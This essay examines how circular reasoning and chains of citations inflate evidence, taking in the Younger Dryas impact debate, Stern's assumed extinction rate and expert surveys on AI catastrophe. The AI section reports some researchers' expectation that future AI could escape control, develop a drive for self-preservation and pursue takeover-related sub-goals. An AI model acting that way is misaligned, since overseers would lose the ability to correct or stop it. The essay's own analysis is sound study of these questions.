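The critics' list of faulty arguments mixes circular ones with others that are merely weak. The Usselo soil, a charcoal-rich layer in north-western Europe, has given a wide range of dates. Sweatman wrote that poor modelling left open the possibility that the sites were all the same age. Holliday and colleagues paraphrase him as arguing that the sites might belong to the Younger Dryas boundary (YDB) and "therefore they must be YDB". He hadn't claimed that, and his actual argument was not circular, though it gave no evidence for or against a common age. Moore, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Holliday et al. (2023):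 Systematic Misrepresentations of Younger Dryas Impact Evidence*, complain that the review often replaces proponents' arguments with weaker versions, and here the complaint would be fair.

The most detailed exchange is about Appleman Lake in Indiana. In 2009, Jacquelyn Gill and colleagues used fungal spores in a core of lake mud as a rough measure of how many large animals lived nearby. They concluded that the animals had declined between 14,800 and 13,700 years ago, well before the supposed impact. Sweatman objected that the core's radiocarbon dates were scattered over nearly 6,000 years, far more than their error bars allowed. He argued that a charcoal layer about 850 centimetres deep, where the spores also declined, could therefore date from the start of the Younger Dryas.

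Sweatman and colleagues report that the critics called this circular without explaining why. They reply that he had other evidence for the impact and was asking whether it could also explain the lake. They are right that the reasoning isn't circular, because the scatter is visible in Gill's own data without assuming a comet.

They also propose looking for platinum, microspherules and nanodiamonds in the charcoal layer. This is a real test because they name the depth in advance and could be wrong. Suppose researchers divide the core into 20 levels, and without an impact the markers would be equally likely to peak at any of them. A peak at the named level would then have a 1 in 20 chance if the hypothesis were false. If the hypothesis made a peak there nearly certain, the likelihood ratio would be almost 20. That ratio would hold only if researchers tested all 20 levels and proponents accepted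 an absence of markers as evidence against the hypothesis.

Sweatman and colleagues go too far when they add that the lake already supports the impact hypothesis, and that people should prefer Sweatman's reading until someone runs the test. If the dates are imprecise enough to allow an age of 12,800 years for the layer, they may also be imprecise enough to allow Gill's age, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

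In *Rebuttal of Sweatman, Powell, and West*, Holliday, Daulton and colleagues (2024) answered a shorter version of the proponents' reply. They stood by their review, again accused the proponents of "logical fallacies", and argued that proponents are responsible for testing their own hypothesis. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the Appleman Lake argument circular.

Proponents also accuse the critics of circular reasoning. Sweatman and colleagues write that if critics reject every valid test as circular, their view becomes "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The accusation would be fair if the critics refused to accept markers as evidence under any conditions, but their objection to the Carolina Bays would disappear if someone dated the marker layer by other means. A charge of circularity is sound when it identifies a premise supported only by the conclusion, and the critic can then name the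 evidence that would support the premise independently.

### Using platinum as a clock

Sweatman and colleagues recommend using the platinum peak to line up sites with one another. In support, they cite a 2017 study by Christopher Moore and others that found platinum at 11 sites where the team expected it based on radiocarbon dates, the other markers, or the position of the last Clovis points.

Some of these grounds are better than others. A radiocarbon date doesn't depend on the impact hypothesis, but the other markers do, since their common age is also in dispute. Clovis points give a rough age because archaeologists have dated them elsewhere. But researchers who use the last Clovis points to find the boundary can't then cite the absence of Clovis points above it as evidence that the impact ended Clovis culture. At the Kolb site in South Carolina, the platinum peak lies between sand dated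 to 17,500–14,300 years ago and sand dated to 10,600–8,600 years ago, which leaves a gap of several thousand years.

The Greenland ice raises a similar problem. Sweatman and colleagues write that, in their model, the platinum spike "defines the onset" of the Younger Dryas there. If so, the spike coincides with the onset by definition, and the match is not evidence. They also say the temperature dropped sharply at the same point in the ice, which is a separate, checkable claim. Holliday and colleagues calculate that, on the timescale now shared by the main Greenland cores, the platinum arrived several decades after the cooling began. If they are right, whatever brought the platinum came too late to start the cooling. Proponents dispute the chemical signal that the critics use to date the onset, so the two sides now disagree about how to interpret the ice.

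### Ways to break the circle

The most direct remedy is to date each marker layer without using the markers. Some sites have passed this test. The critics accept in their own table that a model using dates from above and below the layer places the markers at Pilauco in Chile at the boundary. Sweatman and colleagues say that 17 sites have marker layers dated to within 1,000 years of the proposed event. That makes 17 a better starting point than 58 for judging whether the layers formed at the same time.

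But 1,000 years is a long time for something that supposedly happened at once. In papers published in 2020 and 2022, Ian Jorgeson and colleagues, some of whom later joined Holliday's review, simulated the spread of radiocarbon dates that a single event should produce. They compared it with the real dates and concluded that those were too scattered to fit one event. Sweatman, in *Rejection of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop of the Younger Dryas*, dismisses this as "not even a sensible line of research". His general complaint about the critics' dating is that a laboratory's stated error covers only the measurement, and not old wood, burrowing animals and other things that make a sample's apparent age differ from the age of its layer.

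This is a serious objection to any test that assumes small errors, but larger errors also weaken the case for a single event. Suppose the markers at 17 sites arrived at random times over 1,000 years. The table compares the standard deviation of the dates that researchers should expect in each case.

| Typical error in each date | Spread if there was one event | Spread if arrivals covered 1,000 years |
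|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 50 years | about 290 years |
| 500 years | 500 years | about 580 years |

With errors of 50 years, dates from 17 sites would easily distinguish a single comet from a thousand years of unrelated events. With errors of 500 years, dates that fit the comet would fit the unrelated events almost as well. The radiocarbon calibration curve also has a flat stretch in this period, where samples of different ages give nearly the same reading. That can make layers look closer in age than they are.

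Blind analysis would help with the markers. Analysts wouldn't know which samples came from the boundary, so their expectations couldn't affect what they counted as a microspherule or a nanodiamond. Comparing laboratories is a weaker check, but it has already produced an awkward result for proponents of the impact hypothesis. Sweatman acknowledged in his review that microspherule and nanodiamond results from Lubbock Lake in Texas were inconsistent with the hypothesis, although they came from the laboratory of James Kennett, a leading proponent. Sweatman asked for someone to repeat the work, which is a good request provided that proponents also ask for this when results are favourable.

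Researchers also need to search layers of other ages. At Abu Hureyra, an ancient settlement in Syria, proponents found melted glass in the boundary layer that they say formed at more than 2,200 °C, too hot for an ordinary fire. Other researchers found similar-looking glass in younger layers there and at three other settlements in the region. Holliday and colleagues criticize the proponents for not analyzing the younger glass in the same way. The case for an impact would be much stronger if such tests showed that only the boundary glass had reached these temperatures.

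Greenland's ice offers perhaps the best test, because researchers can date it by counting its yearly layers, without using any of the markers. So far they have measured platinum only in a short stretch around the start of the Younger Dryas. Measuring it through the other 25 cold spells would show whether the platinum peak is unusual. Proponents also report shocked quartz, which geologists generally agree forms only in impacts. If independent laboratories confirmed it in layers dated by other means, proponents would no longer need the disputed markers to argue that an impact happened.

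### From a past comet to a future one

The hypothesis can be used to warn of future impacts because its proponents think remains of the comet may still hit the Earth. They connect it to "coherent catastrophism", the theory that giant comets from the outer solar system sometimes settle into orbits that cross the Earth's, break up, and bombard the planet in clusters. They identify the Taurid meteor stream, which the Earth still passes through, as the debris of one such comet.

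Even with a perfectly dated impact, a forecaster would still have to show that the Younger Dryas fragments came from the Taurid comet, that many large pieces remain, and that the Earth will meet a dense part of the stream within the period of the forecast. As with the dam, one past event provides little evidence about the rate. Sweatman's review cites a 2017 study as evidence that impacts are not so rare. That study inferred repeated airbursts between about 46,000 and 11,000 years ago, but it relied on microspherules and platinum in sediment from mammoth and bison skulls, so the dispute over what those markers mean applies to it too.

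The Younger Dryas impact can also be used in a new circular argument. Sweatman and colleagues argue for the impact partly on the grounds that such an event was "reasonably probable" and that people had predicted it for decades. If a forecaster then cites the impact as proof that the comet theory is right about the danger, each claim is being used to support the other.

Astronomers can study the danger from the Taurids without settling what happened 12,850 years ago. Holliday and colleagues call coherent catastrophism "a preposterous fringe idea" and say that observations of the Taurids in 2019 contradicted it. Sweatman and colleagues reply that the 2019 campaign never took place as planned, and that earlier observations had already confirmed a swarm within the stream. A swarm's existence doesn't show how many of its members are large enough to do serious damage, but a telescope survey could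 count them without relying on the age of any sediment layer.

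## How an assumed extinction rate became a cited estimate

In the spring of 2016, *The Atlantic* and *Fortune* told readers that they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The claim came from a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern had assumed ten years earlier, in his review of the economics of climate change for the British government.

### A number for a discount rate

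Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, which means counting them for less the later they arrive. At a rate of 0.1% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 90% as much as the same benefit today.

Stern thought that people's welfare matters equally whenever they are born. But he accepted that future people might never exist, because a nuclear war or a meteorite might wipe out humanity first. To allow for this in his model, he assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year.

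A rough figure was good enough for that purpose. If Stern had assumed 0.01% instead, the benefit a century away would have counted for 99% of its value rather than 90%. A high figure was also cautious for him, because it gives the future less weight and so weakens the case for spending on the climate now. But as an estimate of how likely extinction is, a high figure exaggerates the danger, and a tenfold error in the yearly rate produces an almost tenfold error in the risk over a century.

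### From "suggested" to "estimated"

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) used Stern's figure to discuss how likely extinction might be. The body of the report said that Stern's review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, describes this wording as technically accurate but misleading, although he notes that the report acknowledges elsewhere that nobody can estimate the yearly risk robustly.

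The report also had a full-page pull-quote of two sentences. The first repeated the word "suggested", and the second began "If this estimate is correct" and made the comparison with car crashes. The "if" meant that the estimate might be wrong, but readers would still have concluded that somebody had made one.

Robinson Meyer then wrote about the report for *The Atlantic*, in *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016). The subtitle quoted the comparison without the "if". Meyer wrote that Stern's review had "estimated" the 0.1% risk, and that the Global Challenges Foundation, which published the report, "estimates" a 9.5% chance of extinction within a hundred years.

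### A correct sum with an assumed input

The 9.5% is just Stern's 0.1% compounded. If humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year, its chance of dying out within a century is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

For car crashes, Meyer used the American death rate of 1 in 9,395 a year. In the *Fortune* article *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, Geier (2016) gave the lifetime risk as 1 in 120 and converted this to 1.2%, but it is 0.83%. The table applies both yearly rates to the same periods, taking a lifetime as 78 years.

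| Period | Extinction, at the assumed rate | Death in a US car crash |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1% | 0.011% |
| A lifetime | 7.5% | 0.83% |
| A century | 9.5% | 1.1% |

Extinction comes out about nine times as likely as a fatal crash, so "more than five times" understates the ratio. But every figure in the extinction column is calculated from the assumed 0.1% at the top. If Stern had assumed 0.01%, extinction would have come out slightly less likely than a fatal crash, and his model gives no reason to prefer either assumption. Anyone who doubts the 0.1% therefore has no reason to believe the 9.5%, which is the same assumption stated for a longer period.

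Human history doesn't support the figure either. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving the roughly 10,000 years since farming began. As with Toba, survival is weaker evidence than it looks, but it gives no reason to put the natural risk that high. Nuclear weapons may have made the last few decades more dangerous, and someone could defend the 0.1% on those grounds, but the evidence would have to come from studying nuclear weapons.

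### What the correction changed

A critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had never offered the 0.1% as an empirical estimate. The report's authors published an erratum that accepted the point and linked to the critique. They also got *The Atlantic* to revise Meyer's article. Its editors added a note explaining that the earlier version had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". The note incorrectly gave the figure as .01, which is 1%. Sandman thinks the authors did as much as anyone could reasonably expect, and that seems fair.

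The uncorrected claim stayed in circulation. Geier's article of 4 May 2016 was still uncorrected on *Fortune*'s site in April 2026. A blog that had copied part of Meyer's article kept the original wording. Cook (2016), writing in *The end is nigh!* on the bioethics site BioEdge, attributed the 0.1% to "scientists" and called the 9.5% "worth worrying about" before reporting that the authors had backed down. He wrote that a mathematician had reviewed the report's calculations, which might lead readers to think the arithmetic was wrong.

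The correction got less attention. The journalist Faye Flam wrote about the controversy for Bloomberg News in May 2016, but her editors didn't run the story because they thought interest in the *Atlantic* article had faded. In April 2026 the Global Challenges Foundation's page for the report didn't mention the erratum.

Sandman says people often mistake modelling numbers for estimates of risk. In 2004 Marty Meltzer, a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), entered a set of assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer program. The program calculated 2 to 7.4 million deaths, which journalists widely reported as the number of people the CDC "predicted" would die from bird flu.

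### When a chain of citations becomes a loop

Calling an assumption an estimate misrepresents what kind of number it is. A citation loop also leads readers to overcount the evidence, because several sources seem to confirm one another when they all trace back to one origin. A chain of citations becomes a loop when someone cites a later figure, derived from the first, as agreeing with the first.

Suppose an author writes that Stern put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, and cites the Global Challenges Foundation's figure of 9.5% a century as support for the same rate. The second figure is the first compounded over 100 years, so it adds no evidence for Stern's rate.

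Meyer came close to this when he credited two organisations with two estimates in the same paragraph. But he didn't claim that the estimates confirmed each other, and in the next paragraph he connected the 9.5% to Stern's "math". Geier also openly derived the 9.5% from Stern. Anyone who copied only the first of Meyer's two paragraphs, though, could easily have treated the estimates as independent evidence.

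Two estimates of catastrophic risk that match to the decimal place probably come from the same calculation, because separate estimates can differ widely. In the review *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) describe researchers on two sides of a debate who used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic. The two sides' answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

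### A conference poll and a missing paper

In 2008, participants in an informal poll at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote up the results, advised readers to take them "with a grain of salt", partly because the answers were likely to reflect cognitive biases.

The forecasting site Metaculus later hosted a question on whether humans would be extinct by 2100, and its background text quoted the poll. Nuño Sempere's *Fixed typos* (2021), an update to a public database of forecasts, preserves the wording. The text also repeated the "grain of salt" warning and explained that people who think extinction is likely are more likely to attend such a conference. This is a reasonable way to cite a weak number, since readers also get the reason for doubting it.

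Forecasters who read the background text saw the 19%, but their median answer was 1% in both July 2019 and 2021, so seeing a number doesn't prove that people copied it. The 19% might still have influenced some of them, because the mean was 8% in 2019 and 7% in 2021. With a median of 1% and a mean of 8%, the upper half of the answers must have averaged at least 15%, though those forecasters may have had other reasons for their answers. Metaculus could have tested whether the poll influenced answers by showing the text to a random half of its users.

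The 1% is not a reliable estimate of the risk either. Metaculus rewards accurate forecasters with points, but no one could receive points for correctly predicting human extinction. A forecaster who cared only about points would therefore answer as close to zero as the site allowed. The background text includes a request to ignore this incentive and predict in good faith.

A number in the database can also become separated from its context. Sempere's update changed the mean in the description from 8% to 7%, but the separate probability field still held 0.08. A program that read only that field would report 8%, which is eight times the median, and would omit the warning about the poll.

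Another figure can't be checked against its source. Several sources cite a 2006 working paper by Robert Pisani, of the statistics department at Berkeley, for a probability of human extinction. Beard and colleagues report that the paper never appeared in print and that no copy is available online. They add that, according to the sources citing it, Pisani based the probability on the Great Filter argument, which holds that the apparent absence of other civilisations suggests that something usually prevents them from arising or lasting, and that this obstacle may still lie ahead of us.

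Pisani's reasoning may have been excellent, but readers without a copy of the work can't check it. They have to take the number from another author who cited it, and more citations don't make it more credible. Critics could at least find the assumption in Stern's review.

### How common weak numbers are

Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Of their 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. These included every source on the threat from AI, a field in which researchers often survey experts.

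They list Stern's figure among individual opinions given without clear reasoning, and note that he used it to set a discount rate. This treats his assumption as a belief about extinction, which is only partly right. Stern would hardly have assumed 5% a year, so his choice partly reflects what he found reasonable. But the figure is weak evidence of his opinion, and even weaker evidence about extinction.

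Beard and colleagues point out that other sciences use expert judgement successfully when evidence is scarce. They are more critical of researchers who study extinction risk for repeating poor estimates when better ones exist. For example, these researchers often cite Robert Decker's 1990 estimate of how frequently supervolcanoes erupt, which is higher than most others and which many volcanologists consider pessimistic. If writers on catastrophe tend to pick the highest figure available, they will seem to agree on a greater danger than the full set of estimates supports.

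Beard and colleagues recommend more use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers, then revise their own. This can expose a figure that nobody can justify. It also makes the final answers depend on one another, so ten experts who converge on 2% have given one joint judgement rather than ten separate confirmations. A later review, *Extinction of the human species*, still describes "deep uncertainty and methodological challenges" in the subject.

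Seth Baum, a risk researcher, replied to Beard and colleagues' review in 2020 and summarized his reply in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's website. He praised the review but observed that the methods it rated best for quality were also the hardest to use. That may help explain why people still cite weak numbers, since citing an old figure is much quicker than convening a panel of experts.

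Baum also stressed that a probability of catastrophe means little until its author says how bad an event must be to count. Stern's figure was for extinction, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues were concerned with any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Meyer argued that the 9.5% therefore "probably underestimates" the risk of a global cataclysm. The broader risk can't be lower than the risk of extinction, since anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth of everyone, but the extinction figure sets a minimum for the broader risk only if it is sound.

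Baum's last point was that people don't always need a number, because an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking however small the risk is. Few precautions cost nothing, so a government with a limited budget still needs rough figures. But according to Sandman, the 2016 report's basic argument was that people take precautions against car crashes even though any one person is unlikely to die in one, and should do the same for global catastrophes. That argument doesn't require extinction to be more likely than a car crash, so the report could have made it without Stern's figure.

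## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe and their shared sources

In 2016, writers who wanted a probability of human extinction had so few to choose from that they borrowed the one Stern had assumed for his discount rate. Many more estimates are available for AI, because researchers have polled specialists many times. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that estimates of the threat from AI rest at least partly on opinion, so a figure for AI usually reflects what some group of people believes. These people know a great deal about AI, and their opinions are therefore worth more than Stern's assumption. How much more depends on where the opinions came from, because many people can give the same answer for the same reason.

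### What "the median researcher gives 5%" means

The best-known figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 the group emailed 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered them $50 and described the survey vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI risk would be no more likely than others to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those whose addresses worked.

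AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. It worded the question differently for each of three randomly chosen groups.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
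| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A median of 5% means that at least half the group gave 5% or less and at least half gave 5% or more, so researchers may still disagree widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. Headlines in January 2024 still reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. Those headlines left out disempowerment, which someone might consider much more likely than extinction.

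The second row of the table should also make readers cautious. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the probability in the second row can't be higher than in the first. Yet the median answer was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts had assigned them at random, and the most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome seem more probable. Grace and colleagues cite another study with a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Graduates who first saw example odds for other rare events gave much lower answers.

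The survey is good evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2023, although 85% of those contacted didn't reply, which leaves some doubt. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that non-response had distorted the results and found no large effect. Whether the survey is also evidence of the danger depends on whether researchers would have given lower answers if AI were safe. The likelihood ratio is above 1 if their answers draw on observations of AI that would have looked different in a safer world, and it is 1 if they would have written 5% anyway because it sounds concerned without being alarmist. Nobody can settle this by checking the researchers' track record, because there are no past AI extinctions to score them on. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and they treat the answers as only part of the evidence.

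### Several kinds of 10%

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

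The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in responses. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more of them answer 10% or higher. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave a probability of at least 10%. In 2024, 51% did so across the three wordings combined.

The survey results were more than 18 months old when they came out, in a month when AI company staff issued many public warnings. One advantage of the delay is that the respondents can't have been reacting to anything that happened in 2026. However, AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

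In a tournament it reported on in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, try to persuade one another. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's probability of human extinction from AI this century as near 3%, but this was the specialists' figure. The superforecasters' figure was roughly a tenth of that, so the two groups still disagreed after hearing the same arguments.

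In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

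| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% in the corner applies only if progress is rapid, so an overall probability requires a probability for each scenario. An earlier summary, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, gave 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is about 4% to 8%. This calculation is rough, partly because it mixes medians with averages and partly because one reader argued that the summary misreported the answers about scenarios.

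Some of the disagreement on the panel was about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who attributed most of the catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. By that reasoning, an expert could count a pandemic as an AI catastrophe because someone had used AI at some point leading up to it.

A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 AI risks each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, IDM reports. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

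| Who | Event | Time limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| MIT panel, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
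| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Surveys, panels and insiders have all given estimates of 10%, but they were answering different questions, so the matching figures don't show agreement. Hubinger is much more pessimistic than the median AI Impacts respondent, who gave 10% for a broader outcome with no deadline. The MIT panel's threshold is so low that a few very expensive cyberattacks might reach it.

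### Dates are a separate question

News reports often combine the probability of catastrophe with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents collectively gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in 2023, and by 2042 in 2024.

These dates depend heavily on wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date for automating every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for automating every task. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives this gap as an example of a framing effect. Asking for the probability by a certain year, instead of the year by which the probability reaches a certain level, also doubled the predicted wait from 17 years to 34.

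Even a reliable arrival date would not establish how likely disaster is. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years closer, while the median probability of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%. Either respondents thought an earlier arrival made little difference to the danger, or they answered one question without thinking about the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did connect the two, since its median for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. A claim that experts have become more afraid needs support from their answers about catastrophe, not just a nearer date.

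### How many opinions a survey is worth

Averaging many estimates works well when their errors are unrelated, because some people guess too high and others too low. It works badly when everyone errs in the same direction for the same reason. Suppose *n* people make estimates, each with an error of variance σ², and the average correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of the average is then

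σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With independent errors it would be σ²/*n*. The number of independent estimates that would give the same accuracy is therefore

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty estimates with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones (20/10.5 ≈ 1.9). Asking more people barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. The last column below is calculated for the 1,321 researchers who answered the first question in 2023.

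| Average correlation | 20 estimates are worth | 1,321 estimates are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,321 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice, and it would still remove more than nine-tenths of the apparent sample.

The correlation between experts' errors about AI catastrophe is unknown. Measuring it would take many cases in which the right answer is known, and there are none. The spread of the answers doesn't reveal it either, since a shared error shifts every answer without changing the distance between them. The researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed widely, but a common mistake could still have made all their estimates too high or all too low.

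A large sample gives a precise estimate of the average opinion. The confidence interval for Grace and colleagues' forecast of dates was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They explain that this was because they had surveyed more people, not because the respondents' own predictions had converged.

### How estimates come to depend on one another

People who worry about AI have often read the same arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got answers from 111, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could switch off a misbehaving one, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The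 other group saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation.

Field also asked about technical terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to many arguments for AI takeover, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field suggests that experts would communicate better about risk if they first learned the concepts. That would make sense if learning the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry may be more likely to read about them. Either way, the worried respondents' estimates will share any mistakes in that literature. The unworried respondents also share a source of error,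 because they tend to treat AI like ordinary software.

Recruitment can add to the dependence. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where he was also based. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven researchers. They firmly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, but seven people from one programme may not provide seven independent judgements. If their judgements had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 1.75 independent ones.

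Views also differ by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may have seen unpublished systems that justify their view, but they also have colleagues in common and often own shares in the same companies.

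The most extreme case of selection is the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the organisers asked them a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, along with the changed wording and the two years of AI progress between the two surveys.

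Estimates can also spread through deference, when people adopt someone's estimate, or move towards it, because that person seems to know more. Prominent people's estimates vary widely. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at effectively zero. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the field "a small world" and mentions that two of the alarmed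 experts it quotes are married to each other. Their views shouldn't be counted as independent, though the marriage doesn't show that either copied the other.

A survey median doesn't show how much respondents worked out for themselves and how much they took on trust. AI Impacts came closest to measuring this in 2023, when it asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when advanced AI would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot". So most respondents had some idea of what their colleagues thought, but the answers don't show whether they had adopted their colleagues' views. Asking each forecaster for two numbers, one based only on their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account, would measure this more directly.

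Many respondents have probably seen the median from an earlier round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods states that the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and that every round has received substantial attention. The headlines about the 5% median appeared eleven months before the next round. A researcher with no firm view might remember that number and give a similar answer, so the survey would then be measuring the effect of its own publicity. This can't fully explain the responses, since the median rose to 10%.

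Kauk studied an extreme case of this kind of dependence. He put the 2023 question to 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots, from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls, so they shouldn't count as 241 additional opinions.

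### Three reports of a four-month doubling

Dependence between estimates is easier to trace when they come with their data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR calculated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

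Three other organisations published slower rates in the following months. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, gave 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Anthropic, a company, gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). A reader could easily conclude that each organisation had confirmed the same trend.

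All three figures depend on METR's measurements. The institute's figure of 4.2 months describes METR's own horizon, at a stricter standard of 80% success. The AI Futures Project builds its forecasts around METR's horizons, and Anthropic's essay relies on METR's results for its models. Each organisation could choose its own starting date and fit its own curve, so their agreement gives some protection against a calculation error, but none against a fault in METR's tasks, which would affect all three. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, the three reports would provide as much information as 3/2.8, or about 1.07, independent estimates.

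METR found a fault in March 2026, and correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The effect on the trend was modest, because a 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling. A model series that seemed to have doubled six times in two years would have doubled about 5.7 times, and its doubling time would rise from 4.0 months to 4.2. A flaw in the tasks could matter more. METR warned in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a range the strongest models had reached.

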